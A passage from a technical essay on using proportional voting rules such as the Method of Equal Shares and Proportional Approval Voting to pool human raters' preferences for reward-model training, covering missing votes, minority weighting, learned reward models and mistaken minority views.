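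These results do not transfer easily to reward training. They concern choosing *k* options from one list, whereas developers choose one answer for each of many prompts. If each prompt counts as a seat to fill, *k* is the number of prompts. Halpern and colleagues' method requires each voter to judge more than *k* options, so each rater would have to judge answers to every prompt.

### A rater who did not see the prompt

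When a rater hasn't seen a prompt, developers can enter an empty ballot, which Chandak and colleagues' model allows. The rater then spends none of their virtual budget on that decision and keeps it for later ones. But one empty ballot breaks a group's agreement on that prompt.

On data like Community Alignment, the axioms therefore guarantee almost nothing. Weak EJR covers nobody, since no rater judged every prompt. Under EJR, even ten raters who judged the same 26 prompts and always agreed would be guaranteed only 26 × 10/3,603 of a decision, which rounds down to zero.

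MES still divides the prompts fairly as long as it decides every prompt itself. Emoji lovers who pay only for emoji answers then win 40% of the prompts, whichever ones they judged. But they may never get the chance to spend their share. Suppose the four emoji lovers in the ten-prompt example judge only the first five prompts. The six opponents outbid them on all five, and the emoji lovers are absent for the rest, so they win nothing and their budgets go unused. If they judge only the last five prompts instead, they win four.

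| Rule | Emoji wins if the four judge prompts 1–5 | Emoji wins if the four judge prompts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares | 0 | 4 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 2 | 4 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 4 | 4 |

PAV gives the same result both times, so it is the safer choice when raters' attendance is uneven. With MES, shuffling the prompts makes it unlikely that all of a group's judgements come early.

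PAV gives the emoji lovers four of the five prompts they judged, which is 40% of all ten, although EJR requires only two. Whether that is fair depends on why they didn't judge the other five. If the developers didn't show them those prompts, the emoji lovers probably wanted emojis there too, and it seems reasonable to compensate them with extra wins on the prompts they did judge. If they skipped those prompts because they didn't care about them, two wins would be closer to their share of the decisions that mattered to them. An empty ballot looks the same in both cases, so developers should record whether a rater saw the prompt.

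Another option is to predict a rater's missing votes from the ones they did cast. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is unlikely to preserve worst-case guarantees. Any guarantee would apply to the predictions, and the predictor's error rate would take the place of *δ*. The food-donation models, which got about 10% of pairs wrong, would leave a 10% group with no guarantee. Prediction is especially risky if the model learns mostly from the majority and fills in a minority's missing votes with the majority's preferences.

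### Keeping track of the doubt

Developers can record how uncertain each prediction is instead of treating it as a vote. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) examines whether a committee satisfies JR for at least one way of completing the missing votes, and whether it does for every way. A computer can answer both questions in polynomial time, even when the number of possible completions is very large.

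Aziz, Kagita and colleagues (2024), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty*, assign probabilities to approvals. An approval that nobody asked about might get 50%, and one that a model predicts with 70% confidence gets 70%. Checking that a given committee is certain to satisfy JR is still fast, but deciding whether any such committee exists is NP-complete in general. Often there is no such committee. If every approval is uncertain, then for any committee, all the voters might approve the same excluded option and nothing else.

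The next best choice is the committee most likely to satisfy JR, but finding it is NP-hard. Even calculating the probability for one given committee is #P-complete when the approvals are independent, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Estimating that probability is much easier. Developers can repeatedly fill in the uncertain votes at random and count how often the committee satisfies JR. After 1,000 rounds, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

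This shortcut relies on justified representation (JR) being quick to check for a committee once the votes are complete. Across prompts, checking even weak JR is coNP-complete, so a single round of the estimate could take too long.

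## Whether the guarantees survive a learned reward model

Learned models can come before the vote or after it. Developers can train a model of each rater or group, as the food-donation project did, and apply a proportional rule to the votes the models predict. The guarantee then covers the predicted votes, and people benefit from it only if those predictions match how they would vote. Developers can also apply the rule to the raters' own judgements and train one reward model on the result. The guarantee then covers the training labels, but training can undo it.

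### Country models as voters

Chandak and colleagues tried the first approach on the Moral Machine survey. Each respondent had made only 13 comparisons, too few to train a good individual model, so they trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 judgements. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. For comparison, they also trained a combined model on 100 judgements from each country.

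The country models then voted on 100 decisions. In one setting, each decision had 100 possible outcomes, drawn from the 500 on which the models disagreed most, and each model approved only its favourite. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between countries and is 0 when all are equally satisfied.

| Method | Average utility | Utility at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
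|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Approval Voting | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Most-approved outcome each time | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Taking turns | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| One combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The proportional rules lower the Gini coefficient only from 0.17 to 0.15, though Chandak and colleagues call their coefficients "much smaller". Compared with the combined model, MES raises utility at the 25th percentile by 0.01 and lowers the average by 0.09. In the other three settings, which varied the number of outcomes and approvals, MES gained at most 0.01 at the 25th percentile. When the outcomes were a random sample, MES, PAV and Sequential Phragmén all came within 0.02 of the combined model on every measure. The countries probably agree too much for the choice of rule to matter, since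 the scoring vectors that Baharav and colleagues fitted to 137 countries were only 21 degrees apart on average.

The combined model picked the most-approved outcome in 87% of rounds, but agreed with PAV in only 76% and with the other proportional rules even less often. Every country had supplied the same number of judgements, but this did not give them equal shares of the decisions.

Country models also repeat the problem within each country. Each model gives its country a single view, which excludes minority views before the vote begins.

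### Language models as voters

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had six language models, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1, vote in place of real people. Much of their data came from a 2023 vote in Aarau, where the city used MES to choose local projects. They gave each model a voter's demographics, political interests and attitudes to various kinds of project, and asked it to fill in a ballot. They then measured how closely this ballot matched the person's own by comparing how the two ordered each pair of options.

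On average, the models' individual ballots matched people's choices only 5.7% of the time in the actual vote and 28% in an earlier survey about it, compared with 84.5% in two-candidate US presidential elections. But under MES and Phragmén's rule, the winning projects from the models' ballots were 69.9% consistent with those from people's ballots. That was 31.6% higher than under the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. MES funds more projects, which makes matches easier, but its advantage was still 22.8% when Majumdar and colleagues counted the same number of winners for both methods.

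They conclude that proportional rules are resilient to the models' mistakes, but their explanation weakens the case for using models as voters. Cheap projects need little support under MES, so they tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, MES kept 84% of its winners even when 80% of voters stayed away. An outcome that depends so little on the ballots will survive bad ones, so this resilience doesn't show that the models represented anybody. Reward training has no equivalent of cheap projects, because every prompt costs the same and only one answer can win each prompt.

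The models' errors also followed voters' traits. For example, support for projects that help the elderly helped explain mismatches between a model's ballot and the person's. A group can lose part of its proportional share when the model makes the same error for all its members, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out. Leaving out people's attitudes to projects reduced consistency by 18.1%, more than leaving out any other information, so demographics are a poor substitute for asking people what they want.

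Changing the ballot format also changed GPT-4o mini's choices for the same person, which were 74.3% consistent across formats, compared with 97.1% for people's own choices. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted differently depending on the voting method and the order of the options. Developers who use MES must choose how to turn preferences into approvals, and with model voters that choice can change the preferences as well as the result. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may predict individuals better.

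Better predictions of individuals may still not help groups. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) considers a common procedure in which developers run a model several times for each voter and record the majority answer. Shifting the predicted probability then affects a voter's recorded answer only if the probability crosses 50%. Suppose a model can't tell 100 raters apart and gives each a 40% chance of liking emojis. Recording the majority answer makes all 100 vote against emojis, while adding up the probabilities gives the correct 40% support.

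MES needs individual votes, though, not just a 40% total. If developers draw each rater's vote separately for each prompt, a different group of about 40 of the 100 raters votes for emojis each time. No rater loses often enough to save much more of their budget than the others, so the plain answer wins almost every prompt. If developers instead draw each rater's taste once and keep it for all the prompts, the same 40 or so raters vote for emojis throughout, and MES gives them about 40% of the decisions.

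Predictions could also fill in for raters who miss some prompts. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses each person's past approvals to learn how much they care about features such as cost and impact, then predicts what they would approve when they are absent. In the ten-prompt emoji example, emoji lovers who judge only the first five prompts win nothing under MES, and accurate predictions of their missing votes would win them four of the last five. But developers can't choose a predictor on accuracy alone. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting missing votes on platforms such as Polis. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of votes, which includes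 minority support.

### What a single reward model keeps

In the second approach, the raters cast their own votes, and a reward model learns from the pooled labels. When each prompt has a plain answer and an emoji answer, MES picks the emoji answer on 40% of prompts. If nothing distinguishes those prompts from the rest, the Bradley–Terry fit again scores the emoji answer 0.41 below the plain one, and a policy that only maximises this reward never uses an emoji.

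The penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve some proportionality. The weight of that penalty is 1/*β* in the formula for the ideal policy. If the starting model uses emojis half the time, a weight of 1 keeps them in 40% of answers, but a weight of 0.1 keeps them in only 1.7%. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) used a weight of 0.05 in all its experiments, which would leave emojis in 0.03% of answers in this example. Even at a weight of 1, the trained policy matches the annotators' split only because the starting model uses emojis half the time. If the starting model used them 20% of the time, the trained policy would use them 14% of the time.

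Developers can get the same reward without MES by picking one rater at random for each prompt and recording that rater's choice. The emoji answer again wins 40% of the labels on average. With 1,000 prompts, it gets 400 labels, plus or minus about 15, under random picking and exactly 400 under MES. That small gain in precision requires ten times as many judgements, because MES uses all ten raters on every prompt and random picking uses only one.

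In the three-answer emoji example, MES can do worse than random picking. If everyone approves only their favourite, "none" wins 60% of the prompts and "many" wins 40%. If the developers record each winner as better than the other two answers, the single emoji loses every comparison and gets the lowest reward, even though every rater ranks it second. Recording a random rater's full ranking would keep its reward in the middle, as its Borda score does.

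### Prompts the reward model can tell apart

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn to favour emojis on some kinds of prompt only. Suppose it can recognise several kinds, where kind *t* makes up a share *q_t* of all prompts and the emoji answer wins a share *s_t* of that kind's labels. A policy trained hard on this reward uses emojis wherever they won more than half the labels and nowhere else. Its overall share of answers with emojis is

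$$\sum_{t \,:\, s_t > 1/2} q_t$$

If there is only one kind of prompt and emojis win 40% of its labels, this sum is zero. If the labels within each kind of prompt all agree, the policy exactly preserves the 40% share that emojis have across all labels.

A proportional rule can separate the labels in this way when groups care about different prompts. Suppose five prompts are about code and five ask for birthday messages. Six raters want plain answers to all ten. The other four want emojis in birthday messages but don't care about code, so they cast empty ballots on the code prompts.

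| Method | Emoji wins on the five birthday prompts |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each prompt | 0 |
| One random rater per prompt | 2 on average |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 4 |
| Method of Equal Shares, code prompts first | 4 |
| Method of Equal Shares, birthday prompts first | 0 |

PAV chooses emojis for four of the five birthday messages, to compensate the emoji lovers for losing all five decisions about code. Its labels give the emoji answer a lead of ln 4, or about 1.39, on birthday prompts, so even a policy trained hard on the reward writes birthday messages with emojis. The random rater's labels put the emoji answer behind on both kinds of prompt, so the same training removes it completely. The proportional rule therefore helps the emoji lovers here, but training gives them more than PAV chose. The policy uses emojis in all five birthday messages, which leaves the larger group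 with five of the ten prompts instead of six.

This depends on raters being able to say that they don't care about a prompt. A forced choice between two answers doesn't record the information that PAV used. The reward model also needs enough labels of each kind to learn the difference, and the difference must show in the text of the prompt. If the emoji lovers' wins depended on something missing from the model's input, such as the day raters judged the prompt, the labels would again look like a 60 to 40 split.

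The mix of requests also matters. If birthday messages make up half of the training prompts but a tenth of users' requests, emojis appear in a tenth of the answers. If developers run MES on a list sorted by topic, the labels can also separate simply because of the list's order.

### Rankings pooled by PSB

Proportional Sequential Borda has less trouble with identical prompts because it produces the same ranking every time instead of alternating. In the three-answer example, it always ranks the answers "none", "many", "one", and a flexible reward model can learn this order exactly. The smaller group still gets its preferred order on one of the three pairs.

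But the smaller group fares worse under the trained policy than if the developers had used no voting rule. In PSB's rankings the plain answer wins every comparison, so its reward lead keeps growing as training continues unless developers penalise large rewards. Training on the raters' own comparisons gives the plain answer a lead of only about 0.27 over its nearest rival. A penalty that would have kept some emojis in the policy's answers when the lead was small may keep almost none when the lead is large.

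PSB's labels can also contradict each other, because each ranking depends on which answers the developers sampled. Suppose answers come in five styles, *a* to *e*, with more emojis at each step. The larger group prefers fewer emojis and the smaller group prefers more. Each prompt gets answers in three styles, chosen at random. PSB ranks the larger group's favourite first, the smaller group's favourite second and the middle style last. So *b* beats *c* when the third answer is *d* or *e*, but loses to *c* when it is *a*.

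A Bradley–Terry fit orders the styles by their total wins, which puts *a* first, *b* and *e* tied for second, and *c* and *d* tied for last. Counting each tie as half a pair, this order agrees with the larger group on seven of the ten pairs and with the smaller group on three. PSB's rankings of three answers agree with the groups on two thirds and one third of the pairs, so the fit loses little. The smaller group loses more from rounding, because its 40% entitlement rounds down to one pair out of three.

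### Why small groups are harder to learn

Some methods learn each group's preferences separately, either to cast votes or to compute an angular mean, so they have less data for small groups. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a standard bound for linear reward models in which the error in a group's estimated preference vector shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Under this bound, the error for a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons can be ten times the error for a model trained on all of them.

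A smaller error is also enough to eliminate a small group's guarantee. The angular mean guarantees a group with share *α* of the weight at least *α* − *η*/180 of the pairs, where *η* is the error in the group's vector in degrees. If the group supplies a share *α* of *N* comparisons, *η* is roughly proportional to 1/√(*αN*), so the guarantee reaches zero when *α* falls to a level proportional to 1/*N*^(1/3). Developers would therefore need about eight times as much data to protect groups half as large.

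Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much this matters in MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. When they repeated its small film-review experiment with fewer and fewer minority raters, the minority's scores fell. The minority needed roughly 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that everyone's preferences are mixtures of a few shared traits. It learns the traits from all the comparisons and learns a separate mixture for each group. It then trains the policy for the worst-off group as before. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive reviews and, to a lesser extent, short ones. In a test with school maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations.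 The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority share of the data | Films: MaxMin | Films: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the groups' true rewards instead of learned ones, the minority scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths. Learning errors therefore lowered the minority's scores considerably under both methods, even when its share was 20%.

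The film results fit the explanation well. MaxMin's scores fall steadily as the minority shrinks, and sharing traits recovers part of the loss. With a 1% minority, the majority's average score also rises, from 0.445 to 0.693.

The maths results fit poorly. MaxMin did better with 1% of the data than with 5%, and SharedRep did slightly worse as the minority grew, falling behind MaxMin at 15% and 20%. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, too small to explain these reversals, though differences between training runs might explain them. In a third test, on helpful and harmless dialogue with a 1% minority share, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

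Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound for SharedRep in which every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This is too strong as stated, because a group that supplied no comparisons would get the same bound as the others, even though nothing in the data would show how its members weigh the traits. Shared traits reduce the amount of data developers need from each group, but they still need some from every group.

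The groups in their tests were also designed to share a preference for brevity in the film reviews, correctness in the maths problems and helpfulness in the dialogue. The two emoji groups disagree about emojis, the only feature in dispute, so a model can learn from the larger group's comparisons that emojis matter to people but not that anyone likes them. Like MaxMin, SharedRep ignores group size when it trains the policy, so its results show how well a model can learn a minority's preferences, not whether the minority gets a proportional share.

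### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on labels pooled by MES or PSB. An and colleagues came closest. Their training losses reproduce other voting rules, but each of those rules picks a single winner and none is proportional. Peters suggested testing whether proportional pooling changes a trained model's behaviour, and simulated raters would make a first test cheap. Developers could split 100 simulated raters 60 to 40 between two fixed sets of tastes and have all of them judge every answer to several thousand prompts. The developers would then know each rater's true preferences and have no missing votes.

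The test needs one set of prompts that don't indicate which group cares about them, and another in which each group cares more about certain topics and its members can abstain on the rest. For each set, the developers would train separate reward models on majority labels, one random rater's choices, all the raters' comparisons, and labels from MES, PAV and PSB. They would then train a policy on each reward at several penalty weights, starting from the same language model each time. They would repeat every run a few times because the maths scores in SharedRep-RLHF changed erratically.

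To test whether the guarantees survive, researchers would measure the share of disputed comparisons on which the smaller group's preference prevails in the labels, in the reward model's scores on new prompts, and in the policy's answers. Comparing these shares would show where the group loses any influence. Sampling about 350 answers from each policy would usually be enough to tell a 40% share from a 30% share.

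The calculations above predict that on the first set, with two answers per prompt, labels from MES and from random raters will produce the same policy, and that strong optimisation will remove the smaller group's answers from it. On the second set, PAV should keep some of the smaller group's answers, while labels from random raters should lose them. MES should keep some only if the prompts come in a favourable order. If PAV has no advantage even on the second set, collecting every rater's judgement on every prompt is hard to justify for training a single reward model, and developers who want proportional answers would do better to set the policy's probabilities directly or train several rewards. If PAV does have an advantage, the next step is to repeat the test with real raters, whose tastes are less tidy and who may not abstain when they don't care.

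## How groups are weighted, and when a minority ranking is a mistake

Every proportional rule takes the groups' weights as given and uses them to set each group's influence. Raising an opposed minority's weight from 20% to 40% changes nothing under majority rule but doubles the number of prompts the group wins under the Method of Equal Shares, so developers who adopt the method have to defend their weights far more carefully. The method also gives groups a reason to sign up extra raters. Kim and colleagues' limit on what a group can gain by misreporting doesn't prevent this, because the limit depends on the group's size.

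### Three sources of weights

The simplest choice is to give each rater equal weight. If a company hires 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, B gets 20% of the weight, so the recruiters effectively decide how much B's views count. Standard training instead gives each comparison equal weight, so a rater who makes 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who makes 20.

Weighting groups by their population shares corrects for lopsided hiring, but developers must first choose a population, such as a country's adults or the model's users, and then the traits that divide it into groups. Demographic traits are only a rough guide to preferences. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women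 did, but agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group they compared was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So giving B 40% of the weight doesn't settle which of B's views should get it. MES can let B's raters decide this if each of them votes separately.

Developers can also set weights deliberately, for example by giving more weight to the people an answer affects most. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. They trained and tested their models using only ratings from the group each post targeted, which gave outsiders' ratings a weight of zero.

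But a rater's identity is an imperfect sign of who is affected. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, found that raters judged harm to themselves differently from harm to others. Among women, this gap was the same whether or not the image showed women. Weighting by expertise has a similar problem, since the two experts who judged each pair in Jha's data disagreed about half the time.

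### What reweighting costs

Suppose groups A and B make up 60% and 40% of the population, but the company has hired 80 raters from A and 20 from B. To match the population, each A rater must carry 0.6/80, or 0.75%, of the weight, and each B rater 0.4/20, or 2%. Each B rater then counts 2.67 times as much as each A rater.

Unequal weights make the pooled result less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

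$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{80 \times 0.0075^2 + 20 \times 0.02^2} = 80$$

The 100 raters provide only as much information about the population as 80 equally weighted raters would. The loss grows quickly as B raters become scarcer. With 95 raters from A and five from B, each B rater carries 8% of the weight and the effective sample size falls to 28.

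Reweighting also magnifies mistakes by raters whose group is weighted up. Suppose everyone in B likes emojis and nobody in A does, but three B raters misread the instructions and reverse all their choices. Recorded support for emojis falls from 20% to 17% with equal weights, and from 40% to 34% with population weights. The same mistake by three A raters would shift only 2.25% of the population-weighted total. If MES divides 100 prompts using population weights, one B rater's budget is enough to buy two prompts alone, while an A rater's is too small to buy one.

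Capping the weights reduces this problem but brings back some of the imbalance. If a B rater can count at most twice as much as an A rater, the effective sample rises to 90 and B's share falls to 33%. Hiring 60 raters from A and 40 from B avoids the trade-off.

### Drawing a representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to correct an unrepresentative pool with sortition, the selection by lot used for citizens' assemblies. They started with 1,394 raters from the PRISM dataset and set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. An algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 raters that met the quotas, maximizing the lowest chance any rater had of being selected.

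They used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel is a single panel drawn from it, and training uses only the 5,737 comparisons that its members made. The Soft Panel keeps all 57,750 comparisons and weights each rater by their chance of selection. In both, a rater's influence doesn't depend on how many comparisons they made. The Hard Panel's training objective, averaged over all possible draws, equals the Soft Panel's.

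Sana and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version with direct preference optimisation. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on the full, unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%.

Representativeness alone can't easily explain the difference between those two figures, since on average both methods aim at the same mix of raters. The Soft Panel didn't have less information either, because its weights add up to 145 and none exceeds 1, so its effective sample is at least 145. Sana and colleagues drew only one Hard Panel, so it may have been a lucky draw. The Hard Panel's smaller dataset also changed the model more during training, but shortening the training to correct for this left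 the order of the models unchanged and narrowed the gaps slightly. The Soft Panel's gain of two points may come partly from counting raters equally instead of counting comparisons. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample, so the panel matched Americans' ages and religions largely with people from elsewhere.

Sortition changes whose rankings are counted but not how they are pooled. In the example above, B is still a minority with 40% of the weight, so a policy heavily optimized for the pooled reward still drops the emojis.

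### Splitting the budget between people and groups

Developers can combine more than one source of weights. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, combined two in a variant of MES that 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, used to divide about 380,000 francs among cultural projects. Half of the budget went to the residents in equal shares. The other half went to eight "impact fields", values such as support for newcomers. Small groups of residents judged the projects against each field and cast its votes.

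The residents chose these weights. Each of them distributed 15 points among the fields, which gave 19% of the fields' half to curiosity and learning and 6% to tradition and history. They also voted on how to split the budget between fields and individuals. The share they preferred for the fields ranged from 20% to 80%, with a median of 50%.

The algorithm multiplies each voter's or field's remaining budget by its support for a project, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. Among the projects whose total covers their cost, it buys the one with the highest total, splits the cost in proportion to each backer's contribution to that total, and repeats. MES instead buys the project whose supporters pay least, so the proofs for MES don't carry over to this algorithm. Yang and Scheurer say it is open to debate whether their method is strictly proportional.

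The same split could work for annotators. If half of the weight is divided equally among the 100 raters and half between groups A and B by population, B gets 10% through its individual raters and 20% through its group vote, or 30% in total. Each B rater then directly controls 0.5% of the weight, so one person's mistake has a quarter of the effect it had under full reweighting, unless it changes the group's vote. However, the group vote hides disagreement within B.

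Having two channels also encourages free-riding. In Winterthur, residents were less likely to give their own points to projects that had received more group support than expected, and some said they skipped projects that the groups had already backed. Yang and Scheurer gave every voter and field a receipt showing how much it had contributed to each project. Similar receipts in reward training would show which group's budget went towards each label, so developers could check whether a group had used its budget on factual errors.

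### When the minority is wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 equally weighted raters share a false belief about a medicine, and 100 prompts are about that medicine. A majority vote labels all the prompts correctly. MES lets the 20 raters determine 20 of the labels, which they get wrong, and the reward model is trained on those wrong labels.

The most serious objection to proportional pooling is that a minority ranking may be a mistake. A difference in taste can entitle each group to a share of the outcome, but a disagreement about facts does not. Majority voting is good at finding facts when raters' errors are independent. If each of 11 such raters is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Peters accepts part of this objection for votes among language models, suggesting that majoritarian rules might be better at avoiding false statements.

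How much damage a mistaken ranking does depends on the kind of error. MES gives little weight to scattered mistakes, because a rater who makes them still pays for the majority's answers most of the time and saves little to spend on wrong ones. But raters who share a false belief can save their budgets together. Proportional Sequential Borda handles each prompt separately, so it can't distinguish an occasional slip from a settled view and gives both their share of the pairs.

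Data from *Diverging Preferences* allow a rough estimate of how much error a proportional rule could add when the minority is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of disputed answer pairs and recorded why the annotators might have disagreed. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Disputed pairs made up 39% and 24% of the two datasets, so disputes involving errors account for 5% to 6% of all pairs. If a 40% minority were wrong in all of these disputes and still won its full share, about 2% of all pairs would get a wrong label. The rate could be much higher on subjects such as medicine, and the researchers may have missed some errors.

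### Separating errors from tastes

One reply to the objection is to use majority voting for questions of fact and a proportional rule for the rest. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a similar separation on a small scale. Three annotators sorted 150 examples into 44 whose prompts had a single correct answer and 106 whose prompts had several, and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. An existing reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the first kind of prompt and 0.57 on the second. This result shows a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that developers could sort individual disagreements reliably.

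Many disagreements have more than one cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, the causes' percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset. Length played a part in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. A rater may prefer an answer because it is short and overlook that it is wrong. Three researchers labelled the causes independently, and their agreement was only moderate, at just under 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

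Even a question that looks factual can have two good answers. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can mean the independence of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. Another reply to the objection, suggested by their accept-or-reject ratings, is to discard the unacceptable answers and then divide the prompts proportionally among the rest. Acceptable answers often lose; one of the three answer positions in their study won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, although a majority found its answer acceptable on 73.

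The threshold is hard to set. If an answer needs acceptance from half of the raters, a 60% majority that rejects all emojis can remove every answer that uses them before the proportional rule runs. If it needs only 20%, answers that repeat the false belief about the medicine pass too. Developers can't tell by counting raters whether a view held by 20% of them is a taste or an error, so they need other evidence.

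**Unusual raters.** Filters for annotator quality often treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which 15% and 19% of the annotators were known spammers. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best.

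Even that could hurt a small group. If a filter removes five of the 100 raters in the earlier example and all five are from B, B loses a quarter of its raters. Under population weights, each remaining B rater then carries 2.67% of the weight, and the effective sample size falls from 80 to 66.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that decided their label. On posts that split the crowdworkers between hate speech and offensive, the words two crowdworkers highlighted overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.59 on average) as when they agreed (0.57). This suggests that they read the post the same way but drew the line between hate speech and offensive in different places. But two people can also highlight the same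 word when one of them misunderstands it, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post can't rule out mistakes.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate correct label for each group and a reliability score for each rater. Raters get low scores if they often disagree with their own group, but a group that consistently disagrees with the others keeps its own label. In simulations with an 80 to 20 split, the estimated scores correlated at 0.81 with raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

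The method needs enough raters from each group. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of the smaller group's true labels when that group made up 30% of the raters. When the group made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few to reach 92%. On real data, the method improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. It also can't detect an error that a whole group shares. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood about a medicine, the model treats that falsehood as the group's correct label.

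The case for a minority's labels is strongest when its members know more about the question than other annotators do. Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned, which is partly a factual question about that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In these disagreements, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. In posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that members saw. Shifting all of the outsiders' labels in one direction would therefore not correct their errors.

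An earlier comparison found smaller differences between groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had African American, LGBTQ and general pools of raters judge 25,500 comments, with five raters from each pool per comment. On a four-point scale, the average rating from each specialised pool differed from the general pool's by at least one point for about 12% of comments. These differences went in both directions, and some would arise by chance with only five raters per pool. Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that targeted communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing members with outsiders hides the range of views among members.

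Developers can get better evidence by asking raters two questions instead of one. Raters would first judge whether each answer is accurate, and developers would pool those judgements by majority vote or check them against a reliable source. Raters would then rank the answers that passed, and a proportional rule would pool the rankings. When raters disagree about accuracy, developers can show them the evidence and ask again. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) observes that fixing mistakes or clarifying the guidelines can generally resolve disagreements that come from error, whereas disagreements rooted in personal beliefs are worth recording. Some people will keep a false belief after seeing the evidence, but this procedure would prevent them from using their share of the weight to support it.
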